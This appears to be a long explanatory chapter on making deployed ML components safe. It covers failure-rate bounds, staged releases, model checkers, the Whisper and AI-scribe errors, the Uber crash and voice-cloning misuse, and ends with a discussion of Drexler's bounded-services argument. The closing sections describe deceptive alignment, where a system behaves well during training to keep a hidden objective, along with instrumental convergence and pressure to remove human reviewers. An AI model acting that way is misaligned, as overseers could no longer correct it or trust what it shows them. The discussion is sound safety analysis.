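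Somebody also has to judge every output. *In the Blind* (2026) counted 102,060 annotation items, covering 48 systems, in the human evaluation at WMT in 2026. Even if every item had tested the same model and none had failed, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about one in 34,000, which allows up to about 29,000 failures a day at a billion daily requests. An automatic judge is cheaper, but if it notices only half of all failures and finds none in n outputs, the upper bound on the true failure rate is 6/n.

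The calculation assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the requests the model will receive. Ten thousand sentences from one hotel's website repeat the same phrases, so they are much less informative than ten thousand from different sites.

Suppose three million test sentences include only 30 warnings about maximum doses, and the model translates all three million correctly. For dose warnings alone, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/30, or 10%. Then a health service adopts the app, and dose warnings rise to 1% of requests. The tests cannot rule out an overall failure rate of 10% × 1% = 0.1%, which is 1,000 times the original bound of one in a million. The original bound no longer applies because the mix of requests has changed, even though the model is the same. Someone who wants the model to fail can change the mix further by choosing a sentence it always gets wrong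 and sending it a million times.

A model can score well on a standard test and still make frequent errors in everyday use. Tencent's earlier translation model, Hy-MT2, averaged 92 out of 100 on a standard collection of sentences translated between English and other languages, but 56% of its outputs on 5,000 samples of real-world text had at least one accuracy problem. Both results are possible because a translation with a small mistake can still receive a high score. AI models did the judging in both cases.

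### Releasing a new version in steps

Clean tests of the old version say little about rare failures in a retrained one, so developers introduce a new version gradually.

Before replacing a model, developers first run the old and new versions on the same stored inputs and compare the outputs. Suppose the outputs differ for 8,000 of 100,000 stored sentences. People compare a random 500 of these pairs and prefer the new version in 200, the old one in 120 and neither in 180. At those rates, the new version would improve about 3,200 of the 100,000 sentences and worsen about 1,920. Its average score would rise, but the developers should still read the 120 cases where people preferred the old version. If most of them are dose warnings, the developers should not release the new version.

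The next step is a trial on a small share of traffic. At a service with a billion requests a day, a 1% trial handles 10 million. A failure that affects one request in a million would occur about ten times a day in the trial and about 1,000 times a day after a full release. Applied in reverse, the 3/n rule gives a 95% chance that such a failure occurs at least once in three million requests, or about seven hours of the trial.

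Developers learn from the failure only if someone notices it. Readers seldom report a fluent mistranslation, so monitoring has to rely on indirect signs. Ordinary code can count how often users restore the original text, the digits in the source and the translation differ, or an output reaches the length limit. It can also track the inputs, so that developers would see from a sudden rise in medical vocabulary that their tests no longer match the traffic. Few teams seem to do this. Nahar and colleagues found model monitoring in only one of the 30 products they examined.

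If monitoring shows signs of trouble with a new model, the surrounding code returns to the old version. This is easy when both versions have the same interface and the developers have kept all the old version's files. For a translator like Firefox's, those files include the vocabulary, because the same token number may stand for a different piece of a word in the new one. Going back stops further failures but does not correct the translations people have already read.

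Google went through these steps in public with Ask Photos, a Gemini-based search feature for its photo app. PhoneArena's *Gemini broke Google Photos search, and users aren't happy* recounts that in June 2025 a manager of the app wrote that the feature's speed, quality and ease of use were not good enough, and that Google had paused the release "at very small numbers". The small release had kept the problem from most users. But complaints continued after the wider release, and in March 2026 Google promised a simple switch back to the classic search, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026). Photo search suits this kind of release because people know which photos they own and notice when one is missing.

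### Using a second model as a checker

Developers may also add a second model to check the first. In machine translation, a quality estimation model scores a translation by comparing it with the source text. It doesn't need a reference translation, so it can run on live requests, which have none. The surrounding code might publish translations that score above a threshold and send the rest to a human translator.

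WMT26 (2026) added a task for this use, in which a checker has to identify error-free passages that a company could publish without human review. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes an entry that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to score each passage. Garland and Berger had to set the threshold using data from earlier years, although the conference had since changed how its human raters worked. They chose settings for which a slightly wrong threshold would do little harm, rather than those with the best result on the old data.

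Quality estimation can direct human reviewers to the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked English translations of texts in Pali, an ancient Indian language, by their risk of error. Of the 500 riskiest, 28% had major errors, compared with 1.4% to 4.6% in the other groups. But those roughly 140 major errors were only about a tenth of the estimated 1,363 in the whole collection. A panel of language models judged the translations and may have missed some errors.

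A checker is much less useful against very rare failures. If one translation in a million is dangerous and the checker raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones, a billion translations produce about 10 million false alarms and at most 1,000 real ones. A reviewer would have to read about 10,000 flagged translations to find a dangerous one.

The two models may also make the same mistakes. Suppose the translator gets 1% of translations wrong and the checker misses 10% of errors. If the two models fail independently, 0.1% of all translations are wrong and pass the check. But if both were trained on similar text, the checker may misinterpret *avocat* as "avocado" in the same sentences as the translator. If it misses 60% of the translator's errors for this reason, 0.6% of all translations are wrong and pass.

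*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models do tend to share errors, particularly if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Adding more checkers helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

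k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation. For ten judges, it gives 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5, which matches their estimate. At the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

A score also becomes less trustworthy once developers use it to choose outputs. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, had a model produce 20 Chinese translations of each English passage and used COMET to pick one. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, and several other learned measures improved too, but chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Earlier studies found that people often prefer translations chosen this way, so the gain may be partly real. But COMET can no longer measure its size, and other learned measures with similar training have the same bias. In a related result, COMET's agreement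 with people on which system is better rose from 0.709 to 0.770 when Lavie and colleagues left out translation systems that had probably been tuned on automatic scores.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find errors the judges share. Hand-written checks, such as comparing digits, also help because they do not come from the text used to train the translator.

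### Blocking a fault that retraining may not remove

When testing or users reveal a serious fault, developers can sometimes block the faulty output in ordinary code. In 2015, the software engineer Jacky Alciné reported that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and, according to the Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, then blocked "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "monkey" and related labels. *Google PHOTOS* criticises the company for not correcting its training data instead.

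Even if the model still matches a photograph with "gorilla", the surrounding code removes the word before anyone sees it. Retraining could not offer the same assurance. To show that a new model made this mistake in fewer than one in a million photographs of Black people, Google would have had to test it on about three million such photographs without a single error. Even with an error rate just below one in a million, a large photo service could have repeated the insult many times.

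The block also prevents the app from finding real gorillas. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reported that this was still the case in May 2023. The Museum of Failure's undated page describes the block as still in place "nearly a decade later", which would be around 2024 or 2025. Whether it also applies to the newer Gemini-based search is unclear, but Google Photos still blocks some words. In August 2026, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) found that searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" returned nothing in either the new or the classic search, even where the drug is legal.

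Blocking a label is practical because an image classifier chooses from a fixed list. But blocking does not correct the cause of the error in the model, so a related mistake may appear under a label that nobody thought to block.

### Approving updates in advance

If medical device regulators require a new application every time a model is retrained, patients may wait a long time for a better version, but if regulators never require one, the model in use may soon differ from the one they assessed.

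The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers manufacturers a middle option, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one, as the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains. The guidance recommends three parts, shown here with an invented plan for software that looks for bleeding in brain scans.

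| Part of the plan | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Description of the modifications | Retrain the model to handle scans from two more makes of scanner |
| Protocol for developing, testing and introducing them | Test on 3,000 scans kept out of training. Release only if the model finds at least 95% of bleeds and does no worse than the old version on any make of scanner |
| Assessment of their impact | The new version might miss more bleeds on older scanners, so the test reports each make separately |

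The manufacturer can release the retrained model if it passes; otherwise, hospitals keep the old one. A version that also looked for tumours would be outside this plan. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance sets out when a change still requires a new submission.

Under such a plan, the FDA approves a procedure before the new weights exist, so patients depend on the quality of the test. If 150 of the 3,000 scans show a bleed and the new version finds them all, it could still miss up to 2% of bleeds in use, by the 3/n rule. If only 30 of those 150 scans come from one of the new makes of scanner, the bound for that make is 10%. To lower it to 1%, the manufacturer would need 300 scans showing bleeds from that make, all read correctly.

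## Harm that a narrow task does not prevent

A release test measures how often a model's output is wrong, but the damage a wrong output does depends on the code or person that receives it. A speech recogniser, a translator and a driving system's object classifier have all contributed to harm, or to a clear risk of it, while doing only their assigned tasks, and a voice generator can do so even when it makes no mistakes.

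### Speech recognition that invents sentences

OpenAI's Whisper converts audio to text, but it sometimes hallucinates, producing fluent text with no basis in the audio. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Careless Whisper* (2024). They used recorded interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes people with aphasia and a control group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each.

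They looked for invented text by running the segments through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Spoken words come out much the same both times, but invented ones usually differ. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about sticks dipped in egg wash. The researchers then checked the suspicious segments by hand.

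They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Those segments produced 312 faulty transcripts over the two runs, and the researchers judged 38% of these harmful. Some transcripts fell into more than one category:

- 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes.
- 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions.
- 8% imitated an authority, for instance by thanking viewers or sending readers to a website.

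These categories describe the text, and the study did not track what happened to people whose words Whisper misreported. The 1.4% figure is probably an undercount, because the method misses invented text that was the same in both runs.

A rate of 1.4% per segment adds up over a conversation. The segments averaged 10 seconds, so a ten-minute consultation contains about 60 of them. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of containing invented text, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.986⁶⁰, or about 57%.

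Whisper also invented text more often for speakers with aphasia (1.7% of segments) than for the control group (1.2%). Speakers with aphasia pause more, and 41% of their recorded time contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. Whisper was more likely to invent text in segments with a larger share of silence.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains why silence is a problem for Whisper. Whisper writes its transcripts with a language model guided by the sound. When there is little speech to guide it, the model continues with whatever text is likely. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on clips without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty.

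| Sound in the clip | Clips | Transcripts containing words |
|---|---|---|
| Room tone | 42 | 61.9% |
| Music | 600 | 97.0% |
| Other sounds without a voice | 1,168 | 89.9% |

Surrounding code can prevent many of these errors. A voice activity detector, a small program that finds speech in a recording, can remove the silence before the model receives it. Whisper's own software also has thresholds for rejecting text when the model rates speech as unlikely or when the text is very repetitive. But Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program for running models on servers, does not offer these thresholds. A company that moves Whisper to vLLM therefore loses part of the protection, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

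### What has improved since 2023

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments again, and only 12 (6%) still produced invented text. In the spring, 312 of the 374 transcripts of these segments (83%) had contained inventions, so the drop is too large to be due to chance. The researchers credit an update to Whisper in late November.

The researchers also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That conclusion is too strong. They picked those segments because Whisper failed on them, and another company's model might fail on different ones.

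Several teams have since reduced the fault inside the model. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports over 80% fewer hallucinations on audio without speech, with no loss of accuracy on speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues cut large-v3's hallucination rate on audio without speech from 86.88% to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals while it ran.

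Training a transcription model on audio without speech can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training data included a lot of such audio. It wrote words on only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it recovered 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for Whisper large-v3. Zolkepli therefore also trained on clips in which a synthetic voice speaks the phrases Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The best resulting model wrote words on one of the 42 room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. On real recordings without a voice, it still wrote words 47.8% of the time.

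OpenAI reports that its December 2025 transcription model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 in an internal test with background noise and silence. The company will shut down its hosted version of Whisper on 26 February 2027, according to its developer documentation. The shutdown will not remove the copies people run themselves, and Zolkepli counts about 4.6 million downloads of Whisper large-v3 a month.

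### From a transcript to a medical record

Invented or altered words matter more in a patient's record than in a video subtitle. An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it, and uses a second model to write a clinical note. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) explains that errors in the transcript compound in the note. The second model also adds errors of its own.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 scribe products for its healthcare providers. Each vendor processed the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals reviewed the notes. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a finding of "no masses". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's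 mental health in at least one consultation.

The reviewers had noticed these errors, but accuracy was worth only 20 of 530 points, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. The pass mark was 371 and no category had a minimum, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. Doctors received guidelines to check each note, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

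Two consultations per product are too few to estimate an error rate. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, collected 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written for 142 recorded or scripted consultations. AI models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of other model runs tried to refute each reported error. At least one reported error remained after this check in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, where none could have taken place.

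The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the panel was. When Fox and colleagues replaced its strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of sampled notes had a failure, depending on the standard, so no single rate is definitive. Two clinicians reviewed samples of the confirmed errors and upheld 32 of 33, so the confirmed errors are mostly real.

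Some errors by AI scribes have reached patients. In England, a scribe changed a test result of "null demyelination" to demyelination, a kind of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026). Another note included an instruction for a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes patients finding mistakes that clinicians had missed. Its evidence is 44 accounts from people who chose to respond, which cannot show how common such mistakes are. Healthwatch also says it is unclear whether scribes make more errors than clinicians do in their own notes.

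Requiring people to review a tool's output does not ensure that they will correct its errors. Fortune (2025) reported on a patient in the UK whose record contained a false diagnosis from an AI tool. Clinicians are supposed to check such output before it enters a record, but the medical practice apparently failed to correct the errors first.

### A mistranslated greeting

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post in which he had written "good morning" in Arabic, with a picture of himself leaning against a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement where he worked. Facebook's translation software turned the greeting into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to a Haaretz report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest.

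Police confirmed only that they had mistakenly arrested a man on suspicion of incitement and then released him. According to Inquirer Technology's *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), they would neither confirm nor deny the other details. The account of the translation therefore depends on Haaretz's reporting.

If that account is right, the model made a bad but ordinary mistake, and Facebook's surrounding code only displayed the result. The mistake would have puzzled a friend of the man, who could have asked what he meant, but the police treated it as evidence. Comparing the Hebrew and English versions would not have helped them because both were hostile, though an Arabic speaker could have recognized the error in seconds.

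Searching translated posts for threats makes this kind of mistake more likely to matter. Suppose software translates 10 million harmless posts and turns one in 100,000 into a threat, producing 100 false threats. If the collection also contains 20 real threats, five out of six apparent threats are false. An investigator who reads only the apparent threats would see all 100 false ones, whereas someone browsing posts at random would hardly ever see one.

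### Written rules in the Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

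| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
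| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The report does not specify which parts of the system were learned. A learned component normally classifies objects from sensor data, while the rules that used the classifications look like ordinary written code.

One of those rules discarded an object's recorded positions whenever its classification changed. A few successive positions would have shown that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each time her label changed, the software lost them and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up a history, the software predicted that an object labeled as a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Uber's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

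The lost seconds would have been enough for the car to stop. Uber's software limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. At 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour, the car needed 42 metres to stop, 26 while the braking built up and 16 after that. A correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was still 74 metres away, would have let it stop with about 30 metres to spare.

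The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. A second rule then delayed braking for one second so that the system could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber had added this delay to compensate for an unreliable perception system, whose false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

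After the delay, a third rule applied: if the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit Herzberg. Braking at the full 7 metres per second squared from the moment of recognition would have reduced the impact speed to less than 20. But with Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, the speed would still have been about 35, so removing the delay alone would have achieved little.

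The car also had Volvo's own automatic braking, which could have acted as a simple form of runtime assurance. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

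The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds, and the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

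Uber's later changes support the view that the written code was as much at fault as the model. The company made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, let it brake hard to lessen the impact of unavoidable collisions, and made Volvo's system available alongside its own. According to Fortune, Uber told the board that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate, and it reflects better classification as well as better rules.

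### Voice cloning and other misuse

Better models and rules against mistakes do not prevent harm when the correct output is what a criminal wants. A voice-cloning service, for example, takes a recording of a person and a text, and produces audio of that person's voice speaking the text. Suppose someone uploads a clip of a young woman from a public video and types "I've had an accident, please send money". The component does its task correctly, and her parents hear what sounds like their daughter asking for help.

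Scammers have used cloned voices to impersonate relatives in distress, celebrities and politicians, according to Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Consumer Reports tested six products in March 2025 and found that four lacked basic measures against cloning a voice without permission. NBC Miami described the results for each company.

| Company | Safeguard | Result |
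|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | The user ticks a box to confirm permission | Does not check the claim |
| Resemble AI | The user records the voice live | Testers got round it easily |
| Descript | The speaker records a specific statement of consent | Somewhat effective |

The companies may have changed their products since then. These safeguards are all in the surrounding code, which has to establish who is asking and whether the speaker agreed. A tick-box records a promise but doesn't check it. A spoken statement is harder to fake because an impostor is unlikely to find a recording of the person saying those exact words. But an impostor could use another service to clone the voice and speak them, so the protection one company offers depends partly on how careful its competitors are.

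A model built for a beneficial task can also be misused. In 2022, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* reported that a model built to help design medicines could be used to propose toxic compounds. The compounds were proposed only on a computer, and making a dangerous substance takes further skills and materials. Still, the model did not need general intelligence to be useful for causing harm. Eric Drexler, a prominent advocate of building AI from task-limited services, also accepts that limiting AI systems to narrow tasks does not prevent misuse.

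### When a narrow output becomes serious harm

Among these cases, only the Uber car acted automatically on a model's output, which is the most obvious danger. The police read a translation and chose to make an arrest, and clinicians accepted notes they could have corrected. Firefox's practice of displaying a translation without acting on it would not have protected the man in the West Bank, because the people reading the translation had the power to detain him.

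The harm from a transcription error depends on how the transcript is used. Few people would care if a film subtitle left out the word "null", but the same omission in a medical record can lead to the wrong treatment, and the mistake may stay in the record for years. A developer who sells a general transcription service may not know how a customer will use it, so the customer has to decide how much checking each use needs.

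The arrest, the medical notes and the crash all involved missing or ineffective review. In each case a person could have caught the error, but only by checking the Arabic post, the conversation or the road instead of relying on the model's output. A clinician who checks a fluent note against memory at the end of a long day is much less likely to catch an error than one who listens to the recording, which is impossible if the clinic has deleted it.

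Thorough review also uses up the time automation saves. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) cites a study of five hospitals in which the doctors who used scribes most saved more than half an hour a day. Replaying four ten-minute consultations would take 40 minutes. A clinic could instead require doctors to confirm each drug, dose and diagnosis separately, which takes less time and covers the errors most likely to injure someone.

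This kind of review depends on the user wanting a correct result. A fraudster who clones a voice will also check the output, but to keep the most convincing version. Against that user, the only useful safeguards restrict access to the component or help the victim recognise the deception.

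## The argument that a bounded task limits risk

The harms described so far came from wrong outputs, badly written rules and dishonest users. People who worry about far more capable AI also fear loss of control, in which a system pursues its own aim and resists attempts to correct it or switch it off. A program that translates French into English seems unlikely to do this, however well it translates. Drexler (2019) built a general argument on that intuition in *Reframing Superintelligence*.

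Drexler was replying to a picture of advanced AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had analysed in 2014, which features a single agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about some state of the world. An agent can reach almost any long-term goal more easily if it stays in operation, keeps its goal intact, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources. Bostrom therefore expected agents with very different goals to pursue these same subgoals, a thesis known as instrumental convergence. Drexler recalls an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an agent told to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

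Drexler's alternative, comprehensive AI services, is a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task. Together they could do whatever a general agent could, including building new services. He used translation as his example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe.

### A task that turns text into text

To a programmer, translation is a function from one string of text to another. Firefox's translator fits this description closely because its weights are fixed and it has no memory of earlier pages. Drexler argues that a stable product with one purpose lends itself to thorough testing, because users get the same system that the developers tested.

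He finds the same form in tasks such as proving theorems and proposing engineering designs. Even developing a translator is a bounded task if someone fixes the data, the computing budget and the deadline. So are the management tasks around it, such as asking users what they need, choosing components and checking quality. A set of services could then cover a very wide range of work without any one system taking on an unbounded task.

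Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that complex work divides up neatly. His example was the blog post itself. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time, and he kept revising that impression. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the post. Ngo accepted that a capable AI might well have parts, but calling every part that does useful computation a service would make each lobe of a human brain a service too. He expected a system whose parts all had jobs that people could specify, or even understand, to lose to one that had learned its own internal divisions.

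He summed up his doubts by saying that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Drexler's answer to this kind of objection is that engineers build a vision system, a route planner and a speech recogniser and then connect them, rather than starting with a universal system and cutting it up. Separate training can also make the result more robust. Driving data rarely shows children chasing balls into the road, but children often chase balls on playgrounds, so a separately trained model of human behaviour can supply knowledge that a system trained only on driving data would lack. He also asked what inputs and objective could possibly train one system to hold a witty conversation, drive a car and do AI research.

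Developers trained language models mainly to predict the next piece of text in a large collection, and the same model could then translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. When Drexler revisited his report in 2023, he wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. He conceded that language models had undercut his argument about the complexity of general systems "significantly (but not decisively)".

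The history of machine translation partly supports both sides. Google's single network translated better than the separate parts it replaced, as Ngo would have predicted. Yet translation as a whole remained a component with a simple interface, separate from tasks such as taking payments. Ngo's objection therefore has little force against a translation service, but much more against the idea that services could run a company or a research programme, where nobody can say in advance where one task stops and the next begins.

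### What training selects for

A translation model could in principle have many abilities besides translation. Drexler expects training to remove them, because abilities that don't serve the task take up memory and time.

Suppose developers score candidate models on translation quality and deduct one point for every 10% of extra computation. A model that also plans driving routes needs 10% more computation and translates no better, so it scores one point lower than a model that only translates. Drexler writes that components under such pressure "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". For this to hold, he says, the task must have limits in space, time and scope, and the objective must penalize resource use and side effects.

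Training removes only abilities that hurt performance on the task more than they help. If route planning improved translations of travel guides by two points, training would favor a model that could plan routes. How far training narrows a model therefore depends on which abilities help with the task, and developers do not know this in advance.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) raises a deeper objection. It distinguishes a system's purpose from any objective the system itself pursues. A bottle cap is for keeping water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. Most image classifiers do not run such a search either. However, a neural network could learn to search over possible actions, comparing them against an objective represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer.

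A model's internal objective can differ from the one its developers used in training. Suppose developers train a program to find the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and a red chair, the program may go skilfully to the chair. Training scores depend on a model's outputs, so they don't distinguish between two objectives that produce the same outputs on the training data.

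On the question of whether a narrow task helps, Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model. Training has a total amount of selecting power, P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It can spend this power on fixed rules for each of N different situations, or on building a search procedure that works in all of them. If a search of strength x costs f(x) to build, each situation benefits from

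(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x.

Let P be 1,000 and let each unit of search strength cost 20. Spending everything on search then gives a strength of 50.

| Number of different situations | Everything spent on fixed rules | Everything spent on search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 per situation | 50 |
| 20 | 50 per situation | 50 |
| 100 | 10 per situation | 50 |

In the model used by Hubinger and colleagues, training favors rules when a task covers few situations and search when it covers many. They admit that the model rests on questionable simplifications, but it leads them to suggest keeping training tasks restricted and building many separate services instead of one general system, a remedy very close to Drexler's. On this point the objection partly supports the argument that a bounded task limits risk.

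Two of their other hypotheses make translation look less safe. The first concerns tasks that benefit from a model of human behaviour. People often plan and search, so a network that learns to predict them well may learn to plan and search too. A translator's training text is all written by people. In a chess report, for example, *la dame prend la tour* means "the queen takes the rook", but word for word it is "the lady takes the tower". A translator needs to know some chess to get this right, and knowing a little about what players are trying to do might also help.

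Drexler recommends penalizing both computation and model size, but the two penalties may have opposite effects on internal search. A penalty on running time should discourage search, because shortcuts learned during training run faster. A penalty on size may encourage it, because a general procedure for solving mazes takes up less space than the directions through one long maze. If a mesa-optimizer appears despite the time penalty, that penalty may favour one that pursues a substitute for the intended objective that is easier to compute.

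The case that most worries Hubinger and colleagues is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to keep its real objective. They illustrate it with a program that runs five times. Its developers want it to reach corner A, but its internal objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The developers correct it if it goes to the wrong corner, but only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, it gets there only once, because the correction sends it to A from then on, whereas going to A on the first two runs lets it reach B on the remaining three.

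Such behaviour requires a system to have an objective that extends beyond the next correction, to represent the fact that training is selecting it for something, and to expect the threat of correction to end. A small translator trained on sentence pairs seems to meet none of these conditions. Its training scores each sentence separately, and knowing how engineers train translators would not help it choose between "rook" and "tower". A general-purpose model's training text, by contrast, includes many descriptions of how companies train and test such models, which makes the second condition easier to meet, and training it on long projects could encourage the first.

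Drexler's later essays dispute the assumption that intelligent systems tend to develop drives. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) traces that assumption to biological evolution, which produced every intelligence we knew before AI. Animals that did not preserve themselves left no descendants. In *The Resource Frame*, he writes that machine learning developers select weights, designs, training procedures and data for how well they perform tasks, not for an individual system's survival. The philosopher Boudry agrees in *What Does AI Want?* and adds that a language model does nothing when nobody is using it.

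This is a good reply to anyone who assumes a survival instinct, but it does not fully answer the objection about red doors. That objection doesn't depend on selection for survival, only on two different objectives satisfying the training score equally well. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that it was unknown whether future systems would. Their paper makes a theoretical case for taking the possibility seriously and gives no probability.

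### A job that ends

Suppose a translation program could take over a second computer in 60 seconds, and the extra computing power would then save half a second per sentence. The takeover would waste 59.5 seconds if the program's whole task were to translate one sentence, but it would recover the 60 seconds after 120 sentences if the goal were to translate as many as possible this year.

Drexler thinks instrumental convergence has a narrower scope than many people assume, because staying in operation and gathering resources are useful for goals that reach far into the future. Google's translation network had no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given. Drexler argues that greater intelligence would not change this, using another of Bostrom's theses, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If that thesis is right, a superhuman intelligence could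 have the goal of translating one sentence.

Minsky's chess player shows how carefully a task has to be worded. The instruction "Play the best possible game" sounds narrow but puts no limit on time or machinery, while "Choose a move within 30 seconds on this processor" limits both.

Even if bounded tasks are safe, people may not be content with them. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* distinguishes tools, which give people information to act on, from agents, which act themselves. A mapping app that displays a route is a tool, and a self-driving car is an agent. Branwen gives two reasons why agents will outcompete tools.

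Companies have an economic incentive to remove human approval, and it grows as the software improves, because a person who has to approve every action becomes the slowest step. If software needs five seconds and a reviewer needs another five, removing the reviewer doubles the speed. If the software then becomes 100 times faster, it needs 0.05 seconds while the reviewer still needs five, so removing the reviewer makes the process 101 times faster.

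People who work with a program may also come to contribute little. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern writes that by around 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting the human players' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but expects the pressure to make that shift to remain.

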